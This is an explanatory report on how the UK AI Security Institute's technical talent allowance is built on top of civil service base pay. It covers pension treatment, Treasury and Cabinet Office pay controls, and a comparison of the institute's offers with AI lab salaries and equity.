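# The UK AI Security Institute's technical talent allowance and whether government pay can compete with AI labs

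## How technical pay at the AI Security Institute is made up

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government's body for testing advanced artificial intelligence. Its staff examine models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, sometimes before their public release. They look for abilities that could help someone mount a cyber attack or make a biological weapon, and they study whether people could lose control of such systems. AISI needs machine-learning specialists, but the companies also want them and can pay far more. Most of AISI's technical offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, well above normal civil service pay. To reach these amounts, AISI adds a "technical talent allowance" (called a "technical allowance" in recent adverts) to an ordinary government salary.

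The government launched the institute at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit in November 2023, building on an earlier Frontier AI Taskforce. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. In June 2026, the institute's advert for a new head, *Director AISI*, gave its size as about 200 staff, over 100 of them technical. Besides testing models, the institute had released Inspect, a free software framework for running such tests, and had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 outside research teams.

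The salaries that the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertises still follow the pay scales of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), although the institute's place in government is changing. Its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, still describes it as part of DSIT, but in July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the department's break-up (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (MLex, 2026) reported that AI policy and "engagement with" AISI would go to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Raconteur reported that the institute itself was moving there. In September the Cabinet Office announced a new vice-chair for AISI (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*,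 2026).

### Grades, base salary and allowance

Civil service pay depends first on the job's grade. Below the senior civil service, the main grades are Executive Officer, Higher Executive Officer (HEO), Senior Executive Officer (SEO), Grade 7 and Grade 6, and each department sets a pay band for each one. In October 2025, DSIT's bands ran from £33,015 to £40,110 for an HEO, from £54,415 to £64,995 at Grade 7 and from £67,250 to £79,440 at Grade 6 (DSIT, 2025). London rates are higher than national ones, and the London band for Grade 7 began at £58,040. DSIT expects newcomers to join at the bottom of the band, so managers have little room to pay more to someone with ten years in industry.

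Most supplements to these bands are small. DSIT's *Lead DevOps Engineer* (2026) advert offered a Grade 7 engineer up to £10,000 on top of salary. An SEO-grade analyst post, reposted on Indeed's *Scientist Training Officer jobs* page, came with £4,585, or £6,475 for someone with a relevant master's degree. AISI's allowance is several times larger. The institute also has its own ladder of levels for technical staff. The figures here come from its summer 2026 advert, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*.

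| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

Each level has a single base salary, so all the variation in pay within a level comes from the allowance. Levels 6 and 7 share the same base, so promotion from one to the other changes only the allowance. The totals are round numbers but the allowances, such as £37,645, are not, so AISI appears to set the total first, subtract the base that the civil service scales permit, and pay the rest as an allowance.

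The allowance exceeds the base salary only at the very top of Level 4, by £290. It adds 63% to the base at the bottom of Level 3 and 94% at Level 7, so the frequent description of it as doubling the salary is now a slight overstatement.

AISI sets a recruit's level according to the scope of the job and the recruit's experience. In the AI Security Institute's *Workstream Lead* advert, a Level 6 recruit sets the research strategy for an area such as cyber or chemical and biological risk, and builds and manages a team of scientists, engineers and policy specialists. Base salaries correspond loosely to the department's own grades. Level 5 falls within the Grade 7 band and Level 6 within the Grade 6 band, both above the minimum.

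AISI tells applicants on its careers page that the allowance is part of their salary, paid in their ordinary paychecks, and that they can spend it however they like. It is taxable like any other pay. The word "allowance" can mislead because it usually suggests money for travel or housing. The adverts call base pay plus allowance "take-home salary", but £145,000 is the figure before tax, so employees receive a good deal less.

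### Three years of frozen totals

In 2025, an advert for a Level 7 researcher on IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* page offered a base of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230, again making £145,000. By summer 2026 the base had risen by £5,835 (8.5%) to £74,605 and the allowance had fallen by the same amount to £70,395, so the civil service pay rise did not increase the total.

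The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed on 30 September 2026, still used the summer figures, but by mid-October its *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio* advert had new ones. Base salaries had again risen, this time by 2.5%, and each allowance had fallen by the same number of pounds, leaving the totals unchanged. Level 7 became £76,475 plus £68,525. The new Level 4 base, £48,540, matches the bottom of the London band in the SEO analyst's advert, which DSIT issued after the July reorganisation. This is good evidence that AISI's base salaries move with the department's scales and that the allowance is adjusted to offset the changes.

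| Level | Total package | Earlier base | Base, summer 2026 | Base, autumn 2026 | Fall in allowance since the earlier base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £48,540 | £6,045 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £63,165 | £7,360 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £76,475 | £7,705 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £76,475 | £7,705 |

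The totals go back to the institute's first weeks. In November 2023, a week after the launch, The Stack's *Britain wants Talent* reported job adverts offering £85,000 to £135,000, compared with an average of about £39,000 for a civil servant in London. One of the jobs, leading the analysis of safeguards on AI models, had a base salary of £54,710 and an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290, for a total of £105,000 to £135,000. At the top of that range, the allowance was almost one and a half times the base.

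The pay for a job at Levels 4, 5 or 6 has not changed in three years. In April 2024 AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, offered senior research scientists at Levels 5 and 6 the same sums. Another advert from that spring, for research scientists at Levels 4 to 6, offered £85,000 to £135,000, with base salaries of £42,495 and £68,770 that were still in use a year later. AISI's advertised range has since widened to include Level 3 at £65,000 and Level 7 at £145,000.

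If prices had risen by 2% a year, the Bank of England's target, the freeze would have cut the real value of the £135,000 salary at the top of Level 6 by nearly 6% between November 2023 and November 2026, to about £127,200 in November 2023 prices. At 3% a year, the cut would be 8.5%, to about £123,500. To keep its original value, the top of Level 6 would have to be roughly £143,300 in the first case and £147,500 in the second.

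The Level 7 package compares even less well with the civil service's own pay rises. Between the 2025 advert and autumn 2026, the Level 7 base grew by 11.2%, and ordinary civil servants whose pay followed the scales got that increase. The total offer to a Level 7 specialist stayed the same. If it had grown at the same rate as the base, it would now be about £161,200.

The adverts give the terms only for new recruits. An employee in post at Levels 3 to 6 may still get a rise through promotion or by moving up within the level's £10,000 range, though Level 7 has no such range. Base salaries may also change, because the move to the Cabinet Office could eventually put AISI on another department's pay scales. On the record so far, though, a higher base would simply reduce the allowance.

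### The pension counts only the base

The pay rises did bring technical staff larger employer pension contributions. The employer pays 28.97% of base salary into the Civil Service pension scheme, and AISI leaves the allowance out of the calculation. For a Level 7 employee in summer 2026, the contribution was about £21,600 on a base salary of £74,605. It would have been about £42,000 on the full £145,000. Excluding the allowance therefore reduces the value of the package by about £20,400 a year, measured by employer contributions.

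Each pound that AISI shifts from allowance to base therefore adds 29 pence to the employer's pension contribution. The changes since 2025 have raised that contribution by about £2,230 a year at Level 7, to roughly £22,150. This is a real gain, but employees don't receive it as cash or in a personal pension pot. The scheme is a defined benefit one, so it pays a retirement income calculated from pensionable pay. If only the base counts, a Level 7 employee builds up a pension on little more than half of their total salary.

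Some adverts make the employer's pension contribution look larger than it is. In the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI* advert, the department promises a contribution of £24,624, or 28.97% of the entire package, alongside a "salary of £85,000". At the same rate, the contribution on the job's base salary of £42,495 would be about £12,300, half the advertised amount.

The base-only wording for the employer's pension contribution is the reliable one. AISI uses it on its careers page and in adverts on its own recruitment site, including *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio*, which was live in late November 2026. *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*, from the same month, lists the same salaries but doesn't mention the employer's contribution. The 2024 adverts also stated that the percentage applied to base salary, and listed a contribution of £11,473 beside a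 salary of £85,000, which is 27% of the £42,495 base. The most likely explanation for the larger figure is a standard form that multiplies the headline salary by the pension rate, which is correct for jobs without an allowance but wrong for AISI's technical jobs. The department should correct it, because someone comparing offers would overestimate the contribution by over £12,000 a year.

### Staff outside the scheme

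AISI's policy, operations and human-resources staff are on normal civil service terms and do not get the allowance. For example, the AI Security Institute's *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* advert lists a salary of £44,620, with no supplement, for an SEO-grade post whose duties include work on the technical allowance. A technical recruit at Level 4, whose base salary matches the London minimum for the SEO grade, starts at £85,000 with the allowance.

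The Director does not receive the allowance either. AISI advertised the post in June 2026 as a senior civil service job paying £100,000 to £162,500, with the Director expected to stay at least three years. The Director runs the institute jointly with its Chief Research Officer and is responsible for policy, national security and operations. The top of the range is £17,500 above Level 7, but the bottom is £5,000 below the Level 5 minimum, so a Director appointed on £100,000 would earn less than many of the institute's researchers. The pension narrows this gap somewhat, because employer contributions are based on pay excluding the allowance. The employer would contribute £28,970 for a Director on £100,000, more than it contributes for a Level 7 researcher on £145,000.

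AISI can also pay technical staff above Level 7. In August 2025 it sought people with long experience of machine-learning research to direct an existing technical team (on safeguards, on cyber and autonomous systems, or on methods for controlling AI) or to propose and build a new one. Its *Research Director* (2025) advert gave £105,000 to £145,000 as the general range for senior technical staff and added that AISI would consider more for this role. The advert named no upper limit, but under the Treasury's senior pay controls a high enough offer needs a minister's approval.

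## Why the allowance exists and which rules permit it

In June 2023 only one of DSIT's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), from which AISI grew, reported this that September and argued that the government needed more such people so that someone neutral could test new models for dangerous abilities. Otherwise, it wrote, "we risk AI companies marking their own homework".

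Ministers wanted technical expertise inside the state as well as independent tests of AI models. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said that governments had to develop "their own sophisticated technical and sociotechnical expertise", and the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page still makes much the same argument. The need for independent tests does not by itself justify high government salaries, because ministers could have paid outside specialists. The Taskforce did work with some, including ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested models with OpenAI and Anthropic.

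Such experts were scarce, and the Taskforce called its recruits "some of the hardest people to hire in the world". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote in October 2023 that persuading leading researchers to join had been the hardest part of building the team. Pay for machine-learning researchers had "ballooned", and leading AI organisations also offered prestige and a chance to learn. Hogarth concluded in DSIT's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) that "we can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission".

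The mission did attract people. By Hogarth's count, the research team's combined experience of frontier AI rose from 3 years in June to 50 in early September and 150 by the end of October. Jade Leung came from OpenAI. One potential recruit had doubted that the government could hire someone like Geoffrey Irving, a leading AI safety researcher, but in February 2024 the AI Safety Institute announced Irving as its Research Director. By then it was advertising salaries of up to £135,000, so Irving's arrival does not show that the mission would have been enough to attract such researchers on ordinary civil service pay.

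The evidence that ordinary pay falls short comes mostly from other technical jobs. *Government's plans to address civil service digital skills gap welcomed* (Horton, 2025) quotes a government report that put a typical central government cyber specialist's pay 35% below that of private-sector peers, which means the private sector pays about one and a half times as much. *Recruiting and Retaining Civil Service Technologists* (Jarnecki and Buckley, 2025), a paper for the policy initiative UK Day One, reports that a former deputy prime minister spoke of five to seven times as much. An allowance that nearly doubles base salary could close the smaller gap but not the larger one.

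Jarnecki and Buckley argue that it is unrealistic for government to match private pay, but that it must pay enough to let people act on their other reasons for joining. Their argument fits AISI's allowance well, since Hogarth admitted that the government could not compete on pay.

### The yearly limit on pay costs

Departments set pay for grades below the senior civil service, within limits that the government renews each year. Under the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Pay Remit Guidance 2026 to 2027* (2026), a department's pay award may raise its pay costs by at most 3.5%. The limit applies to the whole pay bill, so individual employees may get more or less than 3.5%. New allowances and increases in existing ones count towards the limit, but employer pension contributions do not.

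Allowances as large as AISI's would quickly use up that limit. A department with a £20 million pay bill could add £700,000. If it gave ten existing employees the autumn 2026 Level 7 allowance of £68,525, it would spend £685,250 and have less than £15,000 left for everyone else's pay rise. Recruiting another researcher on existing terms is different, because the Cabinet Office measures growth against the cost of the staff a department expects to employ that year. The limit therefore most restricts creating or increasing allowances. This may be one reason AISI's advertised totals have not risen in three years.

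A department that wants to exceed 3.5% must make a business case. If its problem is recruitment or retention, it needs data on turnover, vacancies and its reliance on temporary staff to show that the problem is exceptional and severely threatens its services. It must also show that it pays less than comparable employers, and that people are leaving because of pay rather than something else about the organisation. It must already have tried every option within the limit, and savings must cover the extra cost in the medium term. The department's secretary of state must support the case before it goes to the chief secretary to the Treasury, the minister responsible for public spending. The deadline for this year's cases was 31 October.

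AISI could readily show that its specialists are scarce, but the savings test is a poor fit for it. A department that hires its own software developers can show that it no longer pays contractors, whereas the Taskforce was building something new and had no comparable spending to cut.

Officials can approve a case without a minister if it covers a group of fewer than 500 staff and the extra cost is less than one percentage point above the limit for that group. AISI has about 200 staff, so it is small enough, but this route would allow a rise of less than 4.5%, far too little to create the allowance.

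### The digital pay framework

The civil service already has a standard scheme for paying technical staff more, the Government Digital and Data pay framework. Departments that adopt it pay allowances for hard-to-fill digital, data and cyber jobs, and set each person's amount by assessing their skills every year. These allowances do not count towards the 3.5%. A senior personnel official can approve a department's case for joining, as long as its jobs match the framework's standard profiles.

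AISI's adverts place its research roles outside the framework (under its older name, DDaT) because they require deep technical expertise in frontier AI safety and advanced AI systems. The framework would also have paid too little. According to Jarnecki and Buckley, the top salary for a Grade 7 digital job in most departments is £78,000. AISI's Level 5, whose base salary falls in the Grade 7 band, pays 35% to 47% more than that. Jarnecki and Buckley say AISI pays around double, but that would be about £156,000, more than even Level 7 pays.

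Critics also objected that the framework left out cyber security, which the Cabinet Office now includes. Their other complaints are that departments can choose whether to join, that the extra payments do not follow market rates or inflation, and that retention allowances cannot take anyone above the top of their grade. AISI avoided that limit by going outside the framework.

### No published approval

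Neither AISI nor the government appears to have published the document that approved the allowance. Jarnecki and Buckley say the government classed AISI's salaries as research and development, which counts as capital spending, and that this freed them from the normal restrictions on pay. Markson (2025) repeated this claim in *Uncompetitive tech salaries hindering recruitment, retention*.

The classification may well explain where the money came from. Government budgets separate capital from day-to-day spending, so AISI could have paid its researchers without drawing on the budget for the department's other staff. The classification is a less convincing explanation of who approved the allowance. The Cabinet Office's current exceptions to the 3.5% limit do not include research staff, and in 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce described itself as subject to the same Treasury controls as the rest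 of the department. It seems more likely that the Treasury or the Cabinet Office approved the allowance as a special case and the research budget then paid for it, but without the document this is a guess.

The Cabinet Office has probably since taken over responsibility for the allowance, as the AI Security Institute now describes itself on GOV.UK as part of that department. The Cabinet Office also writes the yearly pay guidance, but the chief secretary to the Treasury still decides the larger exceptions to it.

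### Why the top level stops at £145,000

The Treasury also controls individual senior salaries. When AISI launched, HM Treasury's *Guidance for approval of senior pay* (2023) required the chief secretary to approve any new appointment paid £150,000 or more. The Treasury counted allowances towards this threshold, so AISI could not stay below it by calling part of a salary an allowance. Its top advertised level was £145,000, which was £5,000 below the threshold.

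The pay ladder supports the inference that AISI chose the figure for this reason. Each level, including Level 7, starts £20,000 above the one below. The other levels each have a £10,000 range, but Level 7 is fixed at £145,000. With the same range it would have reached £155,000, and any pay above £150,000 would have needed a minister's approval.

In June 2025 the Treasury raised the threshold to £174,000. A spokesperson said the old one dated from 2017 and pay had risen since (Markson, 2025, *Treasury hikes threshold for when new salaries require senior minister's approval*). AISI could now pay a Level 7 recruit up to £29,000 more without the chief secretary's approval. It has kept Level 7 at £145,000, so the threshold no longer explains that figure. The yearly limit on pay costs or a tight budget could explain it.

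Departments can pay more than £174,000, but HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025) requires them to get approval before advertising a salary above that level. The penalty for a breach can reach five times the pay package. In June 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advert offered £230,000 to £240,000, so the institute almost certainly had approval. For senior civil service posts, the civil service's chief operating officer can give this approval within limits the chief secretary has set.

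Public bodies seeking approval have to supply pay data from comparable jobs and explain why the role needs specialist skills and matters to the government. They can also ask for permission to make several high-paid appointments without seeking approval for each one. In that case, the Treasury expects them to aim for the lower quartile of private-sector pay, the point that three-quarters of comparable private salaries exceed, so they would normally still pay less than most of their private competitors.

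### Hiring without open competition

AISI also had to hire faster than the civil service normally does. Civil service appointments usually follow a fair and open competition, but AISI's candidates were used to starting work about a week after applying. In 2024 AISI took the problem to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment.

The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Commission waive open competition for some appointments, either where the needs of the civil service justify it or to support a government employment initiative. DSIT argued that it had to build the team quickly and could not find the necessary AI skills elsewhere in government.

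The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals", which cover a type of appointment. AISI could use one to hire a small number of people if the role and the selection process met agreed conditions, including technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored how AISI used the approvals, expanded the pilot as AISI improved its reporting, and increased the number of exceptions open to DSIT. It has since extended the approach to other organisations.

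Jade Leung, AISI's Chief Technology Adviser at the time, said this process enabled the institute to "compete successfully" for sought-after specialists. But the Commission was describing its own scheme, and it gave no figures for how many people AISI hired this way or how long it took. Candidates expected it to take one week, which AISI may not have achieved. Its technical applicants now take one or two skills assessments and have two to four interviews, and some jobs also require security vetting. Public scrutiny is also limited, because the Commission publishes only the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 and above, within the senior civil service, and AISI's technical base salaries correspond to lower grades.

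A recruit may also give up some of the usual advantages of government work. DSIT's *UX Engineer* (2024) advert offered £85,000 to £115,000 for a job at the institute lasting 12 to 24 months, and listed "Temporary (not fair and open)" as one of the contract types. Someone on that contract does not get a permanent civil servant's job security. The Institute for Government's *Pay reform for the senior civil service* estimated that the civil service pension in effect removes about half of the pay gap with the private sector, but it compensates AISI's technical staff less because they earn it only on their base salary.

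### Objections within the civil service

The allowance creates large differences in pay between colleagues, even those with similar base salaries. The Treasury wants senior pay to be consistent across grades, and the Cabinet Office says past differences between departments made pay less fair.

AISI can reply that its technical staff have much better-paid alternatives, and the government's test for a pay exception depends on such comparisons. This justifies paying them more but does not determine how much more. Jarnecki and Buckley would extend higher pay to other government technologists, but they calculate that 30,000 digital staff on £81,000 each would cost £2.4 billion a year, or 15% of the civil service's salary bill. By contrast, an average allowance of £50,000 for 100 people at AISI would cost £5 million. The government can afford the allowance because so few people get it, but that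 also makes it seem unfair to those who don't.

Specialists can also earn more than their managers. The Chief Research Officer's advertised salary starts £67,500 above the Director's maximum, although the two lead AISI jointly. When the Treasury lets a public body approve its own high salaries, it normally requires that none of them exceed the chief executive's. AISI can reasonably defend the difference because the Chief Research Officer needs a substantial record of original frontier AI research, while the Director's work in policy and operations is more like other senior government jobs. The Treasury accepts specialist skills and competition for staff, as well as responsibility, as reasons for higher pay.

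Another worry is that departments will bid against each other for staff. The Cabinet Office asks them to consider how their pay proposals could reduce this "internal market for skills". The Institute for Government describes moving departments as one way senior civil servants have been able to raise their pay. A Grade 7 digital specialist on £78,000 would gain at least £27,000 by moving to Level 5 at AISI.

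This objection is weak for AI researchers, because other departments had few to lose. It is stronger for general engineers. The UX engineer post was open to civil servants on loan, so AISI could draw on people whom other departments also needed, at salaries those departments could not match. The full allowance would be easier to justify if AISI reserved it for jobs that need frontier AI expertise, since that need is its stated reason for leaving the digital framework.

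AISI's managers still see pay as a problem. In its 2026 advert for a pay and reward lead, AISI called pay and retention "top priorities" for its Director and Chief Technical Officer, and asked for help with "non-standard reward approaches". The recruit would also gather market data and compare AISI's pay with other employers', which is the kind of evidence the Treasury and the Cabinet Office require for an exception. The advert listed "improved clarity and momentum on senior pay and technical allowance issues" as one measure of success.

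## How the package compares with pay and equity at AI labs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all hire researchers in London, so AISI's candidates can join a lab without leaving the city. The lab job closest to AISI's own work is Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* post, which carried a salary of £260,000 to £370,000 in mid-2026. The recruit would develop ways to keep AI systems safe when they behave unexpectedly, and build deliberately misaligned models to study how failures arise. The recruitment site Built In classes the job as mid-level. AISI pays £125,000 to £135,000 at Level 6, where a recruit leads a whole area of research. The bottom of Anthropic's range is almost twice the top of AISI's, and £20,000 more than the most AISI offered in June for its Chief Research Officer.

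### Salaries before equity

Work on making models more capable can pay even more. Anthropic offered £260,000 to £630,000 for a research engineer studying how models improve with scale. OpenAI advertised £170,000 to £445,000 plus equity for a *Researcher, Training* role on the London team that produces its large language models. The bottom of that range is only £25,000 above AISI's Level 7, though OpenAI wanted people who had already contributed to major training runs.

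Lab salaries are also rising, while AISI's totals have not changed. In January 2026 Anthropic listed the same alignment job at £250,000 to £270,000, and within months the top of the range had risen by £100,000. The midpoint of AISI's Level 6 fell from 50% to 41% of Anthropic's midpoint.

But few people can choose between the two. Anthropic warned applicants that it was prioritising its San Francisco teams and might not reply to London candidates unless they were an unusually strong fit. For a good researcher who would not get that job, the alternative to AISI pays less than Anthropic would.

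Google DeepMind may be much closer to AISI on salary. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), a London advert from July, gave no figure, but the company publishes salaries in North America. *Research Scientist, World Models, DeepMind* gave a US range of $147,000 to $211,000 before bonus and equity, or about £111,000 to £159,000 at an assumed rate of $1.33 to the pound. In Canada, Google DeepMind offered a senior research scientist C$185,000 to C$191,000, plus a 15% target bonus and equity. At an assumed C$1.85 to the pound, the Canadian salary and target bonus total about £115,000 to £119,000, which is less than the salary for Level 6 at AISI.

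Some DeepMind researchers may be able to move to AISI for a similar salary, mainly giving up their shares. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from pay in Toronto, which is a poor guide to pay in London.

### How equity pays

Labs usually grant equity when someone joins. Restricted stock units are a promise to hand over shares on set dates, while options are a right to buy shares at a fixed price. Both normally vest in stages, often over four years, and an employee who leaves early loses whatever has not vested.

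The value of an employee's options changes by a larger percentage than the share price. An option to buy a share at $20 is worth $63 if the employee uses it when the market price is $83. If the share price halves to $41.50, that gain falls by about two-thirds, to $21.50. If the price doubles to $166, the gain rises to $146. The value of a restricted stock unit halves or doubles with the share price. Equity is also less certain than salary. Google DeepMind tells London applicants that grants of Alphabet stock are discretionary and not guaranteed.

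Employees of a private company cannot sell their shares on an exchange, so they usually wait for a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from staff at an agreed price. About 600 OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares this way in October 2025, according to *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 36氪. Around 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each, and the others averaged about $8.3 million. OpenAI let people sell only shares they had held for two years, which excluded most of its recent recruits. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had together cashed out $14 billion by June 2026.

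Anthropic's staff now hold shares in a listed company, which floated on 20 November at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Not everyone can sell at once, because companies and their banks usually impose a lock-up, a period in which existing holders must keep their shares. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company was considering longer lock-ups than usual. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported that Anthropic's filing staggered the dates on which restricted shares could become eligible for resale.

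At Anthropic's IPO price of $83, the 2.8 billion shares behind outstanding options and stock units were worth $232.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). That averages $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees. Compton (2026) described the same windfall in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*.

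This average is almost no guide to what a recruit gets today. It doesn't subtract what option holders must pay for their shares, and options make up 63% of the total. It also mixes recent recruits with people who joined when the company was worth a small fraction of its present value. Anthropic was worth $1.6 trillion after its first week of trading, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, compared with $965 billion in May. A grant priced at the flotation would double only if the company reached a value of roughly $3.2 trillion. Offers of $100 million or more, which Meta has used to try to lure a few researchers from its rivals, are rarer still.

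### A worked comparison

The comparison below is for a researcher with two offers, one from AISI at Level 6 and one for Anthropic's alignment job in London. It uses the midpoint of each salary range, which is £130,000 at AISI (autumn 2026 terms) and £315,000 at Anthropic (mid-2026 terms). AISI's employer pension contribution is 28.97% of the £76,475 base, and the comparison assumes that Anthropic contributes 5% of salary.

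The equity is also an assumption, since Anthropic does not state the size of its grants in its job adverts. The researcher is assumed to receive stock units worth £800,000 at the flotation price of $83, or about 12,800 shares at $1.33 to the pound. A quarter of them vest after a year, and the researcher can sell those immediately. The table uses three possible share prices for that day: half the flotation price, the same price and double. It leaves out bonuses, tax and employees' own pension contributions.

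| One year's pay | AISI Level 6 | Anthropic, London | Anthropic as a multiple of AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | £130,000 | £315,000 | 2.4 |
| Salary and employer pension | £152,155 | £330,750 | 2.2 |
| With equity, share price halved ($41.50) | £152,155 | £430,750 | 2.8 |
| With equity, share price unchanged ($83) | £152,155 | £530,750 | 3.5 |
| With equity, share price doubled ($166) | £152,155 | £730,750 | 4.8 |

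The pension narrows the gap only a little. Even if Anthropic's shares became worthless, its offer would be worth more than twice AISI's. The £800,000 equity grant is the least certain number, and each £100,000 added to or taken from it changes Anthropic's yearly total by £25,000 at a flat share price. If AISI paid its highest Level 6 salary and Anthropic paid its lowest salary with no equity, Anthropic's offer would still be worth 1.7 times AISI's.

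Tax narrows the gap in pounds. Both salaries are above £125,140, where income tax at 45% and National Insurance at 2% leave an employee in England with 53 pence of each extra pound. The £185,000 difference in salary is therefore worth about £98,000 a year after tax. That is still a lot to give up, particularly for someone hoping to buy a home in London.

### Does AISI need to close the gap?

To match the midpoint of Anthropic's salary range, AISI would have to raise the Level 6 allowance from about £53,500 to £238,500, before offering anything in place of equity. The argument for paying more is strongest for senior people, who have the highest lab salaries and often large stock grants that have not yet vested. If a researcher has £400,000 of unvested stock and the share price doubles, they would give up £800,000 by leaving. A rising share price therefore makes existing lab staff harder to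 recruit. It matters less to someone choosing a first job, because a company can offer new recruits fewer shares when each is worth more.

AISI seems to accept part of this argument. It offered its Chief Research Officer roughly £100,000 more than a Level 6 researcher, which it probably wouldn't have done if it thought public purpose was enough to fill the post.

Equity can also help AISI recruit people once they have sold it. An OpenAI employee who made $8.3 million in the 2025 sale received more, before tax, than AISI's top Level 6 salary would pay in 45 years. Such a person can afford to work for the government. But government staff cannot have significant conflicts of interest, as Bloom, a researcher at AISI, has pointed out. Someone with a large holding in a company that AISI tests would probably have to sell it before joining, and a lock-up could delay the sale.

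Others argue that AISI offers things a lab does not. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become AISI's Research Director and later became its Chief Scientist. When he joined, he argued on AISI's website that safety work was understaffed everywhere, but that technical work close to policy was even shorter of people, especially senior ones. He expected to have much more impact at AISI than on a lab's safety team, and all but one of the people he consulted agreed.

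He still held that view two years later. In *Reflections on AISI*, published in May 2026, Irving described being asked, within days of arriving, to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies. More recently, people across the British government and abroad had read AISI's test results for Anthropic's Mythos model. He also no longer believed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside a lab. Some of it does, such as work that needs very large training runs or complete access to a new model's internals. But he thought company safety teams used a narrow range of strategies, which left plenty for outsiders to try.

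Since leaving AISI, Irving has said more bluntly that many safety researchers at labs should move to governments. Labs already employ many of these researchers, Irving argues, so if one leaves, colleagues will pick up some of the work. A government has few people who can explain the technical evidence to ministers, so one more makes a larger difference. The argument applies to the next person to move, and Irving accepts that it would probably be bad if everyone left the labs together.

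This is a good argument, though it comes from someone who has been recruiting for AISI, and it depends on how replaceable a particular researcher is. Someone running a lab's only project on a neglected problem might do more by staying. The argument also persuades only people who already care about impact and can live on the salary, and it doesn't show that there are enough of them for AISI to hire.

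AISI also does not fully control one of its main attractions for researchers, access to unreleased models, because it has no legal power to make companies share them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked labs to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had done their own reviews, and that access returned only after 17 days. A researcher who accepts half the salary to test models before release therefore depends partly on diplomacy for the chance to do that work.

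### Hiring and keeping staff

AISI has persuaded some people with other options to work there. Its technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung joined AISI from OpenAI in 2023 and was still there three years later, when the Cabinet Office announced her promotion to vice-chair and a second role as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American computer scientist, turned down the prospect of a technology job in San Francisco and leads AISI's red team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses (The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026)).

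Bloom writes that the more senior AISI's staff are, the more likely they are to have chosen AISI over a frontier lab they could have joined. He allows that some junior colleagues may hope to join one later. For them, AISI's lower salary may be an investment. Ellie O'Shea, a recruiter, made a similar point when the institute opened, telling The Stack that security clearance raises what a person can earn afterwards. Better prospects help AISI recruit but could make staff harder to keep, since they could earn more elsewhere as they gain experience.

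Irving's departure is weak evidence about pay. He left for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco area, and then founded a non-profit research organisation, Resolution, instead of taking a lab job. He planned to continue advising AISI, and in his farewell post he invited experienced research directors to apply for his job.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI has brought top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. But their evidence is the Civil Service Commission's account of its own scheme, an account that gives no hiring figures. Individual success stories also leave out everyone who declined an offer or never applied. A fair test would need the share of offers accepted at each level, how long senior vacancies stay open, and how many technical staff leave each year and for which employers. If acceptance were high at Levels 3 and 4 but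 low at Levels 6 and 7, for example, AISI would have good reason to move money towards its senior posts.

Turnover figures would need careful reading, because people also leave for reasons other than pay. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 on stress and burnout at the institute. Those are problems of workload and management, which a larger allowance would not fix.

### Higher pay and motivation

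In *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) tested the objection that raising public salaries might attract people who care more about money than about the work. They ran a field experiment in Mexico, where the government was hiring community development agents for poor municipalities. The advertised wage was randomly set at either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month at each of 106 recruitment sites. The higher wage drew applicants who scored better on intelligence tests and had earned more in previous jobs, and they were no less inclined towards public service. It also made people more likely to accept an offer. The researchers estimated that a 1% increase in the wage raised the supply of recruits by about 2%.

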